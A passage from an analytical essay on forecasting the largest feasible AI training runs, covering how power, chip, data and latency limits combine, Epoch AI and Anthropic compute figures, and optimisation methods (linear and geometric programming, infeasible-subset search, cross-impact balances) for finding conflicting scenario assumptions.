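| Perfect positive dependence | 1.4 to 22 GW |
| Independent | 2.1 to 15 GW |
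| Correlation of −0.7 | 3.3 to 9.5 GW |

The top row comes from multiplying the two low values together, and then the two high values. Its most favourable case also requires a 432-day run, although Epoch AI thinks runs are unlikely to exceed a year because developers will want to start again with better methods. With the negative correlation, fast chip progress usually comes with shorter runs, so their effects partly cancel and the range narrows to a factor of about three.

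### Why the smallest median is still too high

The median of the minimum is at most the smallest of the limits' medians, so reporting that smallest median as the model's median result is at best correct and usually too high. Suppose power has the smallest median. The minimum can never be larger than the power limit, so whenever power is at or below its median, the minimum is at or below that value too. This happens at least half the time, and the other limits can only add more low outcomes. The argument holds whatever the dependence between the limits, and it works for any other percentile.

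The gap can be large if several limits are similar. With four independent limits that have the same distribution, the median of the minimum is at the 16th percentile of that distribution. If the distribution is lognormal with an 80% range spanning a factor of 100, like the power limit's, the median of the minimum is a sixth of the shared median. Taking a maximum, as in the choice between one campus and several, has the opposite effect, and the median of the maximum is at least as high as the largest median.

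The same problem arises with the probability of reaching a target. If each of four limits has an 80% chance of allowing a certain training run, the chance that all four allow it is about 41% if the limits are independent and 80% if they are perfectly dependent. The lowest possible chance, given by the Fréchet inequality, is 20%.

Epoch AI's ranges give similar numbers. If each limit is lognormal with the published 80% range, there is about an 80% chance that chips allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, an 82% chance that data does and a 50% chance that power does. Latency is almost no obstacle. The chance that all four allow the run is about 32% if the limits are independent, 50% if they are perfectly dependent and 11% under the least favorable dependence.

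The true dependence between the limits is probably positive. Run length, for example, enters the calculations for power, chips and latency, so a longer run raises all three limits. The power limit may also have a higher median than the midpoint of its range suggests, because 8 GW for seven months would support nearly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore a reasonable central value, but these ranges don't justify much more confidence in it.

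High cases are even easier to misread. The smallest of the four upper ends is 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which someone might report as the 90th percentile of the largest feasible run. Under the same assumptions, the largest feasible run has only about a 1% chance of reaching that size if the limits are independent, and at most a 10% chance whether or not they are.

### What happened after 2024

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again concluded that the trend could continue. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time, and that power demand for frontier AI would grow about 2.1x a year, slightly less than the 2.4x implied by a 200-fold increase over six years. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also projected in 2025 that the largest training runs would need 4–16 GW in 2030. The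 earlier 6 GW estimate is within that range, but the two are not independent, because Epoch AI worked on both and extrapolated similar trends.

*AI in 2030* also includes a figure that shows when the limit on the share of chips one run can use would start to matter. Training compute grows 4–5x a year and installed chip capacity only 2.3x, which is possible for now because the largest runs use only about 2.5% of that capacity. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and run length stays the same, that share almost doubles every year. In about three and a half years it would reach 26%, the most that the 2024 analysis expected one run to get. Longer runs would delay this because they need fewer chips at a time.

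By 2026, the power available at a single site was well above the path in the 24x calculation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 MW of IT power in September. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 1.1 GW. A cluster that started at 27 MW in mid-2024 and grew 2.4x a year would have needed about 190 MW by that September. From 1.1 GW, the largest site has to grow about 1.45x a year to reach 5.6 GW by the end of 2030, or 1.85x a year to reach the 16 GW at the top of the EPRI range.

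Training compute has not always followed a trend of 4x growth a year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of those models set new performance records. Growth of 4x a year from the largest runs of 2024 would give about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, at least eight times what each of those models used.

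The trend describes the industry's single largest run, while the disclosure covers most of one company's models, so the comparison has to allow for that difference. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, so it can't be low just because it leaves out later training.

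### Feasible runs and chosen runs

Power and chips can hardly explain why these runs were so small. With H100 chips at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a site the size of Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in four to five days.

Money was not the obstacle either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, it would cost about $200 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

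Anthropic had other ways to use its compute and to improve its models. Kaplan attributes the low training compute to rapid algorithmic progress. Reinforcement learning also improved Anthropic's models, as it did OpenAI's o3. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet's score on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, with almost the same pretraining loss. A company may also choose to delay training. Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

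A forecast of actual training runs therefore needs one more term:

actual run = min(feasible run, run the developer chooses)

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated what size of training run would be technically feasible by 2030, but left open whether companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. Small runs in 2026 are therefore no evidence against its estimate. If a company tried to build a much larger cluster and couldn't get the power, that would be evidence against it, and a completed run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would confirm it.

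The distinction matters more for anyone who reads the 4–16 GW range as a forecast of demand. That range extrapolates a trend in the size of training runs, and a developer that gets the same performance from a smaller run may not follow the trend. The developer's total electricity use could still grow just as fast if it uses the saved compute for experiments or serving users.

### When limits respond to investment

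Epoch AI's 2024 model assumes that power supply will not grow beyond what utilities and analysts had forecast, even if there is a shortage. Epoch AI called this assumption conservative. The model's correlations allow power and chip production to grow quickly together, but if one grows faster than the other, the model does not adjust either.

The same analysis can be used to estimate how much such a response could change. Running the full median supply of chips would take about 25 GW, which is 17 GW more than the 8 GW in the central power example. Building 17 GW of gas plants would cost $15 billion to $43 billion, depending on whether they capture their carbon emissions. The chips would cost around $400 billion at Epoch AI's projected prices, so the plants would add only 4–11% to the bill and allow a run three times as large as 8 GW could support. On cost alone, power is a soft constraint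 that a developer with such a budget would probably remove.

Extra spending can raise the power limit only after a delay. Epoch AI notes that gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, but that new transmission lines typically take about ten, and grid connections are also slow. It expects a large expansion of power to require a decision three to five years ahead. A responsive model therefore has to make each year's power supply depend on investment several years earlier. Otherwise, a surge of spending in 2029 would wrongly raise the power limit for 2030.

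Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies a simple model of this kind to AI research. It takes over an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and AI systems, who use research compute to test their ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. The next table shows the effect of a fourfold increase in labour under this equation and under two simpler rules, assuming that neither input was in surplus at the start.

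| Rule | Research compute unchanged | Research compute also grows 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of labour and compute | 1x | 4x |
| Labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 | 2.1x | 4x |
| Labour × compute | 4x | 16x |

The minimum rule assumes that extra researchers add nothing without more compute, while the simple product assumes that each input keeps its full value however scarce the other becomes. When compute is fixed, the equation gives a result between the two. When compute adjusts, the equation gives the same result as the minimum rule, which is a quarter of the simple product's result.

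The response also changes the forecaster's conclusions about causes. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the model includes the compute that Anthropic would have added in response. If that is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than the METR figure suggests. The argument depends on Anthropic being able to get the compute, which limits on chips and power could prevent.

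A fuller model would also determine the budget. In Epoch AI's GATE model, for instance, investment in AI and the economic growth that AI produces affect each other. In an appendix to the 2024 analysis, Epoch AI roughly estimates how strong the incentive to invest could be. It assumes that full automation would make consumption practically unlimited and that people discount the future by 2% a year. Getting automation in 20 years instead of 30 would then be worth giving up 26% of consumption every year until it arrives, or nearly $5 trillion a year in the United States.

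Epoch AI calls these assumptions aggressive, and the result depends on how much time the investment saves. By the same formula, bringing automation forward by only one year would be worth about 2% of consumption. Someone who uses such a model to justify a very large budget therefore has to show that the money would speed up automation by as much as the model assumes, even though some of the spending would be delayed for years by the wait for power lines and factories.

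## Algorithms that find which assumptions conflict

An analyst can check one equation and a handful of assumptions by hand. In a larger scenario model, several equations share quantities, and assumptions from different parts of the model can conflict without anyone noticing. Optimisation algorithms can determine whether any values satisfy all the assumptions at once. If none do, the algorithms can identify a small group of assumptions that conflict.

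### Four claims about a training run

Suppose a scenario makes four claims about how the largest training run will change over eight years:

| Claim | Growth factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Compute must grow by at least | 10,000x | 4 |
| Power can grow by at most | 100x | 2 |
| Energy efficiency can grow by at most | 10x | 1 |
| Run length can grow by at most | 3.2x | 0.5 |

Compute is the product of power, efficiency and run length, so the logarithms of their growth factors add. If *c*, *p*, *e* and *t* are the growth of compute, power, efficiency and run length in orders of magnitude, then:

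*c* = *p* + *e* + *t*

The claims become *c* ≥ 4, *p* ≤ 2, *e* ≤ 1 and *t* ≤ 0.5. The equation and all four claims are now linear, meaning that they only add up multiples of the variables. A linear program, which searches for the best values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, can therefore test whether any values satisfy all five. None do, because power, efficiency and run length contribute at most 3.5 orders of magnitude and the compute claim requires at least 4. The scenario falls short by 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2.

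Yet any three of the claims are consistent:

| Claim left out | Compute | Power | Efficiency | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Power | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Run length | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Annual growth rates also fit this form, because the logarithm of *g* to the power *n* is *n* times the logarithm of *g*. One linear program can therefore cover every year of a scenario and find conflicts that appear only in later years. The minimum rule from the previous section fits too, because a run that is within the smallest limit is within all of them. A choice, such as training at one campus or at several, requires a separate program for each option. The scenario is impossible only if every option is infeasible.

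### Narrowing each range

Interval propagation is simpler and needs no optimisation software. The analyst gives every quantity a range, uses each equation to calculate which values the other ranges allow for each quantity in it, and removes the rest. The analyst repeats this until the ranges stop changing or one is empty.

In the example, power has to make up whatever efficiency and run length cannot, so *p* ≥ 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. But the scenario also requires *p* ≤ 2, so no value of *p* is possible.

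The method is also useful when the assumptions don't conflict. If compute had to grow by only 3 orders of magnitude, the same calculation would give *p* ≥ 1.5, *e* ≥ 0.5 and *t* ≥ 0. The scenario would then be possible, but only if power grew at least 32-fold and efficiency at least 3.2-fold. An analyst who had set only upper limits might not have noticed these minimums.

However, interval propagation can miss a conflict. Suppose three factors can each grow by between 0 and 1 order of magnitude, a shared budget limits any two of them to a total of 1, and the scenario needs a total of 1.6 from all three. No single constraint rules out any value in the three ranges, so propagation leaves them unchanged. But adding up the three pairwise limits counts every factor twice and gives at most 3, so the total cannot exceed 1.5. A linear program would find this conflict because it considers all the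 constraints together.

After a long series of such steps, it can also be difficult to work out which constraints caused the conflict (Chinneck, 2007, *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*).

### A proof that fits on a few lines

The mathematician Gyula Farkas published a result in 1902 that provides this explanation. According to Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then one can multiply each inequality by some number that is zero or positive, add up the results and get an obvious contradiction. For a system written as *Ax* ≤ *b*, where *A* contains the coefficients, *x* the variables and *b* the limits, this means that there are multipliers *y* ≥ 0 with:

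*y*ᵀ*A* = 0 and *y*ᵀ*b* < 0

In the example, all the multipliers are 1:

| Source | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Compute claim | −*c* ≤ −4 |
| Power claim | *p* ≤ 2 |
| Efficiency claim | *e* ≤ 1 |
| Run length claim | *t* ≤ 0.5 |
| Identity | *c* − *p* − *e* − *t* ≤ 0 |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The variables cancel, and the last line is false. A reader can check this proof by adding five lines, without trusting the software that found it. If the claims were consistent, a reader could confirm that just as easily by checking one set of values that satisfies them all.

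The multipliers also show how much each assumption matters. If the scenario limited power growth to 1.78x a year (0.25 orders of magnitude) instead of 100x over the eight years, the multiplier for that claim would be 8, because any increase in the annual rate applies in all eight years. Raising the rate by 0.0625 orders of magnitude, to 2.05x a year, would therefore close the gap.

If the limits on power, efficiency and run length are 95th percentiles instead of physical maxima, the proof gives an upper bound on the probability that compute can grow 10,000-fold. By the earlier rule for factors whose dependence is unknown, that bound is 15%.

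### The smallest conflicting group

An irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) is a group of constraints that cannot all hold, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. With the identity fixed, the four claims are an IIS.

A method Chinneck calls the deletion filter finds an IIS in a longer list of constraints by dropping one constraint at a time and testing the rest. If the rest are consistent, the dropped constraint was needed for the conflict, so the filter puts it back. Otherwise, the filter deletes it permanently.

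Suppose the scenario also limits growth to 2.5 orders of magnitude for training tokens and 2 for parameters. Compute growth also equals token growth plus parameter growth, so these limits allow compute to grow by up to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

| Claim dropped | Are the remaining claims consistent? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ≥ 4 | Yes | Put back |
| Power ≤ 2 | Yes | Put back |
| Efficiency ≤ 1 | Yes | Put back |
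| Run length ≤ 0.5 | Yes | Put back |
| Tokens ≤ 2.5 | No | Deleted |
| Parameters ≤ 2 | No | Deleted |

The filter leaves the original four claims. The analyst should exempt the two identities from deletion, since dropping an equation that is true by definition would not fix anything. Chinneck describes software that lets users mark constraints as exempt.

A model can contain several conflicts. If the limits were 2 for tokens and 1.5 for parameters, they would allow compute to grow by only 3.5, so the compute claim would conflict with them as well as with the energy limits. The deletion filter returns only one IIS, and which one depends on the order of the list. In the order above, it would delete the claims about power, efficiency and run length and report the conflict between the compute claim and the limits on tokens and parameters. If an analyst then found more training text, the scenario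 would still be impossible because the conflict with the energy limits would remain. Chinneck therefore recommends repeating the search after each repair.

An analyst could also look for the smallest set of claims whose removal would resolve every conflict. In this case, removing the compute claim is enough. No known method always finds this set quickly in a large model, but trial and error works for a short list.

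Many commercial programs can search for an IIS. Chinneck cites a 2003 survey in which 27 of 44 linear programming packages offered some analysis of infeasible models. The solver described in SAS's manual *The Linear Programming Solver* searches the bounds on individual variables as well as the equations that link them. This matters for scenario models, where the bounds are usually the assumptions in dispute. The algorithm doesn't explain why the claims conflict. *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis in an Infeasible Linear Program* leaves that task to "humans or artificially intelligent assistants".

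### Reporting the smallest repair

Boyd, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *A tutorial on geometric programming*, describe two ways to find the smallest change that makes a model consistent. Both keep the equations exact and relax only the inequalities. One minimises the largest factor by which any claim has to change. The other gives each claim its own factor and minimises the product of those factors. In the example, the first method changes every claim by 0.125 orders of magnitude, or 33%. The second gives a total change of 0.5, which the analyst can make in any one claim or divide among them:

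| Repair | Compute | Power | Efficiency | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (infeasible) | 10,000x | 100x | 10x | 3.2x |
| Change all four equally | 7,500x | 133x | 13x | 4.2x |
| Compute only | 3,200x | 100x | 10x | 3.2x |
| Power only | 10,000x | 320x | 10x | 3.2x |
| Efficiency only | 10,000x | 100x | 32x | 3.2x |
| Run length only | 10,000x | 100x | 10x | 10x |

Boyd and colleagues note that the second method usually leaves most constraints unchanged, which suggests which ones to relax. But all the repairs in this table have the same total, so the software's choice between them would be arbitrary. The analyst can give some claims a higher weight, so that changing them adds more to the total. For example, run length might get a higher weight because a tenfold increase would turn a 72-day run into a two-year one, which is longer than developers are likely to accept. These weights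 are judgements, and the report should state them.

A useful report lists the conflicting claims, the size of the gap as a factor, and what each single repair would require. For this scenario, it could read: "The limits on power, efficiency and run length together allow compute to grow 3,200x, not 10,000x. To reach 10,000x, power would have to grow 320x, efficiency 32x or run length 10x." Reporting only the repair the software picked would hide the alternatives. The next section discusses how hard each repair would be to achieve.

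### Sums and geometric programming

Some constraints apply to sums, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Suppose training uses 30% of all computing power today and inference uses 70%. Over the next five years, the total can grow at most 100-fold, but the scenario requires training to grow at least 250-fold and inference at least 50-fold. Training would need at least 0.3 × 250 = 75 times today's total, and inference at least 0.7 × 50 = 35 times. Either alone would fit within the limit of 100, but together they need at least 110.

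Geometric programming can handle both products and sums of this kind. Boyd and colleagues define a monomial as a positive constant times powers of positive variables, such as power × efficiency × run length, and a posynomial as a sum of monomials. A geometric program allows two kinds of constraint:

- A monomial equals 1. In logarithms, this is a linear equation.
- A posynomial is at most 1. In logarithms, this is a curved but convex constraint.

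Dividing by total capacity puts the example into the second form:

training / capacity + inference / capacity ≤ 1

A constraint is convex if, whenever two points satisfy it, every point on the straight line between them does too. Here, the line is straight on a logarithmic scale. Because of convexity, a solver cannot get stuck in one region while a solution exists elsewhere, so it either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that there are none. According to Boyd and colleagues, a small desktop computer in 2007 could solve a geometric program with 1,000 variables and 10,000 constraints in under a minute. In the example, if only the capacity limit can be relaxed, the smallest relaxation is a factor of 1.1, meaning that the scenario is infeasible by 10%.

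An analyst who can only use a linear program can replace the sum with two simpler requirements, that training and inference each fit within the total. This check would miss the conflict above. But the sum of two quantities is at most twice the larger one, so in any conflict the check misses, the sum exceeds the total by at most a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. That may be acceptable in a scenario that covers many orders of magnitude.

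Geometric programming cannot handle a lower limit on a sum, such as a rule that training and inference together must use all the available chips. Suppose one scenario uses 99% of the chips for training and 1% for inference, and another does the reverse. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, each activity gets about 10% and four-fifths of the chips are idle, so the constraint is not convex. Constraints with subtractions cause the same problem. *Geometric Programming 101*, a guide to the GPkit software package, calls problems with such constraints signomial programs and warns that solvers cannot guarantee finding the best solution. Chinneck notes that when a solver for general nonlinear problems fails to find a solution, it is unknown whether one exists, so the failure does not prove that a scenario is impossible.

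In this case, the analyst can avoid the problem by fixing training's share, for example at 40%. Training and inference are then both constant fractions of capacity, so the constraints become linear in logarithms again. The analyst can repeat the test for other shares. *Disciplined Geometric Programming* (Agrawal, Diamond and Boyd, 2018) extends the approach to a wider class of functions that also become convex when every variable and function is replaced by its logarithm.

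### Why checking pairs is not enough

The four claims show that checking every pair, or even every group of three, can miss a conflict. Helly's theorem gives a group size that is large enough for convex sets. If every *n* + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in *n*-dimensional space have a point in common, then all the sets have a point in common.

Each claim in a scenario defines a set of this kind, made up of the combinations of values it allows. The identity determines compute from the other three quantities, so the example has only three free variables, and *n* + 1 is 4. Checking every group of four claims is therefore enough to find any conflict, however many claims the analyst adds about the same quantities, but checking only groups of three can miss one. A theorem that Chinneck quotes implies the same limit on the size of an IIS for linear inequalities.

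Pairwise checks are reliable when there is only one variable. If several sources give ranges for the same growth rate and every two ranges overlap, some value lies in all of them. But with 20 free variables and 40 claims, the analyst would have to check every group of 21 claims, or about 130 billion groups. A linear program instead tests all the claims at once.

### Pairwise methods for qualitative scenarios

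Many scenarios include factors that have no natural units, such as the quality of government. Analysts usually check these for conflicts by asking experts about two factors at a time.

Cross-consistency assessment starts with a list of factors and a few possible states for each. Experts judge whether each pair of states could occur together, and the analyst discards every combination that contains an impossible pair. Ten factors with three states each produce 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs to judge. Each impossible pair rules out a ninth of the combinations.

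*Sociotechnical imaginaries of a secure future* describes a similar procedure for scenarios about policing and security. The researchers rated pairs from 1 for total inconsistency to 5 for strong mutual support, first separately and then by consensus. For example, they judged that security authorities were unlikely to adopt new technology if innovation was slow.

This approach saves a lot of work, but it would accept the impossible training run, because each pair of claims is possible. It could also reject possible scenarios. For example, an expert who assumes that efficiency will improve only tenfold might rate 10,000x growth in compute as inconsistent with 100x growth in power. The approach would then discard any scenario that combines the two, even if efficiency improves enough in that scenario to allow both.

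Cross-impact balances also use judgements about pairs, but add them up. Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, explain the method. Experts rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. For a given scenario, the analyst then calculates:

score of a state = sum of the influences on it from the other factors' states in the scenario

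consistency of a factor = score of its state in the scenario − highest score among its other states

A scenario is only as consistent as its least consistent factor, and it is perfectly consistent if no factor is below zero.

Their example has three factors: population, income per person and education. Each can be low, medium or high, which gives 27 scenarios. In a scenario with low population, high income and low education, low population contributes −9 to the score for low education and high income contributes −11, for a total of −20. These numbers exceed the usual range because the researchers had standardised the ratings. Medium education scores 7 and high education scores 13. Subtracting the higher of these from −20 gives education a consistency of −33. Only three of the 27 scenarios are perfectly consistent. One has low population, high income and high education. The other two have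 high population, one with medium income and education and the other with low income and education.

Because the method adds up influences, it can find some conflicts that don't appear in any single pair of assumptions. In the training example, the limits on power, efficiency and run length might each weigh only slightly against fast compute growth, but together they could outweigh everything in its favour. However, the scores have no units. Experts would probably give the same ratings if the limits added up to 4.1 orders of magnitude instead of 3.5, even though the scenario would then be possible. Strong support from other factors can also outweigh a physical impossibility that experts have rated at −3. Analysts should therefore exclude combinations that break hard constraints before calculating any scores.

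Schweizer and colleagues interpret an inconsistent scenario as an unstable situation that is likely to change, so a low score does not mean that the scenario is impossible. A country with high income and poor schools can exist, but they would expect its income or its schools to change.

### What the method found in climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios based on four main storylines about the future of society. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied cross-impact balances to these scenarios in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

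Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail about an earlier version of the study. Some highly carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and remained highly robust when Schweizer changed the judgements. The scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions became much more consistent if global environmental policy had a stronger influence. Schweizer concluded that the IPCC's scenarios were not equally plausible as long-term trends, although the IPCC had presented them as equally plausible.

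Finding the missing futures is more useful, because a group that writes a few storylines by intuition cannot compare them with all the alternatives. Researchers later applied the method to the next generation of climate scenarios, using 13 factors with three outcomes each, which gives about 1.6 million combinations. Nineteen experts provided judgements for a matrix with 1,404 entries. The 1,000 most consistent combinations had inconsistency scores of 0 to 9, while the worst scored 93 or more.

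However, consistency doesn't measure how likely a scenario is. Schweizer pointed out that global emissions had been following the highest rates the IPCC considered, but climate researchers now consider the highest scenario from their previous round implausible (see the first section). A carbon-intensive future can be self-reinforcing once it exists and still become less likely as technology and policy change.

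The method can also supplement numerical models, which often take assumptions about society as external inputs. In a report, Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, used the method to check ten such assumptions shared by environmental models. The agency warned that without such a check, models could rely on combinations of assumptions that ignore how these factors affect each other.

### Constraints that nobody has written down

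All these algorithms find conflicts only among the constraints someone has entered. If the analyst left out the identity *c* = *p* + *e* + *t*, a linear program would find the four claims consistent, because nothing would connect compute to power. Similarly, the data-centre forecasts discussed earlier contained no conflict over chips until London Economics International added an estimate of chip supply.

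A wrong constraint causes the opposite error. The consultancy's estimate of chip output was too low. A linear program that used this estimate and limited US buyers to half of the world's chips would have produced a logically valid proof that the forecasts were impossible. But the proof would have listed the growth rate of chip production, so a reader could have identified it as a number to question. Analysts should therefore publish the full list of constraints with the result.

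The size of the gap also matters when an equation is only approximate. For instance, the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out some of the operations in a real model. If a scenario is infeasible by 0.02 orders of magnitude, or about 5%, the approximation may explain the conflict, but it could not plausibly explain a gap of 0.5 orders of magnitude.

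## What to do with impossible combinations

A simulation that draws each input separately will often produce combinations that break a limit. The analyst can discard those cases, cap their results at the limit, redesign the model to prevent them, or keep them labeled as stress tests. Each option assumes something different about the world, and the same inputs can lead to different answers depending on which one the analyst chooses.

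### Three factors and a limit of 100

Suppose a result is the product of three independent factors, each equally likely to be 10 or 1, and cannot exceed 100. Of the eight equally likely combinations, only the one with three 10s breaks the limit, because its product is 1,000.

| | No limit | Discard | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product is 1 | 12.5% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Product is 10 | 37.5% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
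| Product is 100 | 37.5% | 42.9% | 50% |
| Product is 1,000 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Average product | 166 | 47 | 54 |
| Chance that a given factor is high | 50% | 43% | 50% |

Discarding the combination in which all three factors are high removes one of eight equally likely cases, or 12.5%. Each factor is high in three of the remaining seven, so its chance of being high falls from 50% to about 43%. The factors also become negatively dependent. If one factor is high, each of the others has a one in three chance of being high, compared with one in two if the first is low. If two are high, the third must be low.

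This is the right response if the three high values could never occur together, as with the three 40% shares of the world's chips in the first section. At least one of those shares must be wrong, so the limit provides information about the inputs.

Capping keeps the impossible 12.5% of cases in the simulation but changes their product to 100. It assumes that all three factors can be high and that some of their potential goes to waste, as when a company buys more chips than it can power. Capping applies the minimum rule to the final result. However, the capped cases still list three factors of 10 with a product of 100, which contradicts the model's equation. An analyst who used those inputs to calculate something else, such as the cost of the chips, would have to assume that someone would pay for the unused ones.

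A redesigned model specifies which factor is lowered to avoid an impossible combination. If the third factor drops to 1 whenever the other two are high, each product has the same probability as with capping. But every case now satisfies the equation, and the third factor's chance of being high falls to 37.5%, while the other two stay at 50%.

The last option is to report the 1,000 separately, as what would happen without the limit. It then has no probability and does not count towards any average or percentile.

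### Capping in a forecasting model

Epoch AI used both capping and discarding in a 2023 model of when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model multiplies investment, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic progress, and compares the result with an estimate of the effective compute that such AI would need. It limits investment and algorithmic progress with a smooth cap:

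capped value = *l* × (1 − e^(−*v*/*l*))

Here *v* is the uncapped value and *l* is the limit. The formula slows growth gradually instead of stopping it suddenly, but it also lowers values that are within the limit. A value exactly at the limit loses 37%, and a value at a tenth of the limit loses 5%.

The model also draws the limits at random. For example, the largest share of world output that could go to a single training run has an 80% range from 0.0137% to 1.46%. Random draws suit a soft constraint because nobody knows exactly where it lies.

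Caps are also easy to get wrong. The published formula for gains from specialised hardware uses the larger of the projected gain and 250x, although a cap requires the smaller. Taken literally, the formula gives a gain of at least 250x from the first year. The error is probably only in the write-up, but someone who rebuilt the model from it would get a very different forecast.

### When discarding changes the inputs

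If the limit is wrong, discarding combinations changes every input without warning. Suppose someone enters a limit of 10 in the three-factor example instead of 100. The simulation then discards half the cases, and each factor's chance of being high falls to 25%, although the model's description still gives it as 50%.

If a limit is wrong, discarding results above it can change inputs unrelated to the error. For instance, a limit based on a poor estimate of electricity supply would also lower the simulated rate of algorithmic progress. If the factors are independent and lognormal, discarding the highest products lowers the average logarithm of each factor in proportion to its variance on the log scale, so the average falls four times as far for a factor with twice the spread. This is sensible if the limit is right, because the least certain estimates should change the most, but readers are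 also least likely to notice a mistake in those estimates.

Epoch AI's 2023 model discards sampled growth rates for the world economy below −1% a year. Only rates below −100% are impossible, so someone may have confused a fraction with a percentage. The rule removes 1.8% of the draws and raises average growth from 2.58% to about 2.66%. That hardly affects the forecast, but the rule excludes possible futures in which the economy shrinks by more than 1% a year.

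Analysts sometimes discard cases that are possible. Until January 2024, Epoch AI's charts for the same model left out the simulations in which transformative AI did not arrive by 2100. The model gives a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and 91% by 2100, so leaving out the other 9% of simulations would raise the chance for 2030 to 63%.

An analyst who is unsure of a limit can run the model with and without it and weight the two results by her confidence in the limit. If she is 80% confident in the limit of 100, the case with three high factors has a probability of 2.5%, and each factor has a 44% chance of being high.

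### When the wording of a constraint changes the answer

Discarding impossible combinations is less straightforward when the constraint is an equation. Suppose an analyst has two independent estimates of how much power a group of data centres will use, one from chip sales and one from grid data, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 GW. Both describe the same quantity, so they have to be equal.

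Two random draws almost never match exactly, so the analyst has to accept near matches. These could be pairs that differ by less than 0.1 GW or pairs that differ by less than 1%.

| Pairs kept | Average power | Chance of more than 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Differ by less than 0.1 GW | 5 GW | 50% |
| Differ by less than 1% | 6.7 GW | 75% |

The percentage rule allows a difference of about 0.09 GW at 9 GW but only 0.01 GW at 1 GW, so it keeps nine times as many pairs near 9 GW as near 1 GW. However small the tolerance becomes, the chances stay close to 50% and 75%, even though both rules represent the same equation, written once as *x* − *y* = 0 and once as *x* / *y* = 1.

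This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. An exact match between continuous quantities has zero probability, so keeping only the matches does not determine a single answer. The analyst also has to specify what counts as a near match. An upper limit such as "the product is at most 100" avoids the paradox because the cases it excludes have a definite probability and are the same however the analyst writes the limit.

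The simplest solution is to draw one quantity and calculate the other from the equation, as with the accounting identities earlier. But this ignores the separate estimate of the second quantity. To use both estimates, the analyst has to state how large the error in each could be and whether it is a fixed number of gigawatts or a percentage.

Statisticians encountered the paradox in simulation models for which they had separate estimates of the inputs and the outputs. With an early method, Bayesian synthesis, the results could depend on how the modeler chose to express the parameters. Its successor, Bayesian melding, works in three steps:

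1. Run the model to find the distribution of the output that the inputs imply.
2. Combine it with the separate estimate of the output, usually through a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions.
3. Give more weight to inputs whose outputs became more likely, and less weight to the others.

Both distributions in the second step describe the same quantity, so switching from gigawatts to logarithms changes them in the same way and doesn't affect the answer. In the power example, the chance of more than 5 GW is 50% either way.

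Melding can also make results beyond a limit less likely without ruling them out. In the three-factor example, the inputs imply a 12.5% probability that the product is 1,000. If outside evidence puts that probability at 0.5%, the geometric mean with equal weights is 2.5%, before the analyst rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the outside evidence put the probability at zero, melding would remove the result, just as discarding does, so melding cannot correct a limit that the analyst has wrongly treated as certain.

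### Choosing what to redesign

Redesigning a scenario means choosing which assumption to change. After the electricity check described in the first section, Epoch AI lowered the cost of the largest 2030 cluster in both the aggressive case and the median case, where it fell from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The check covered every AI model in each scenario, which mattered because total training compute in the median case was about five times that of the largest run.

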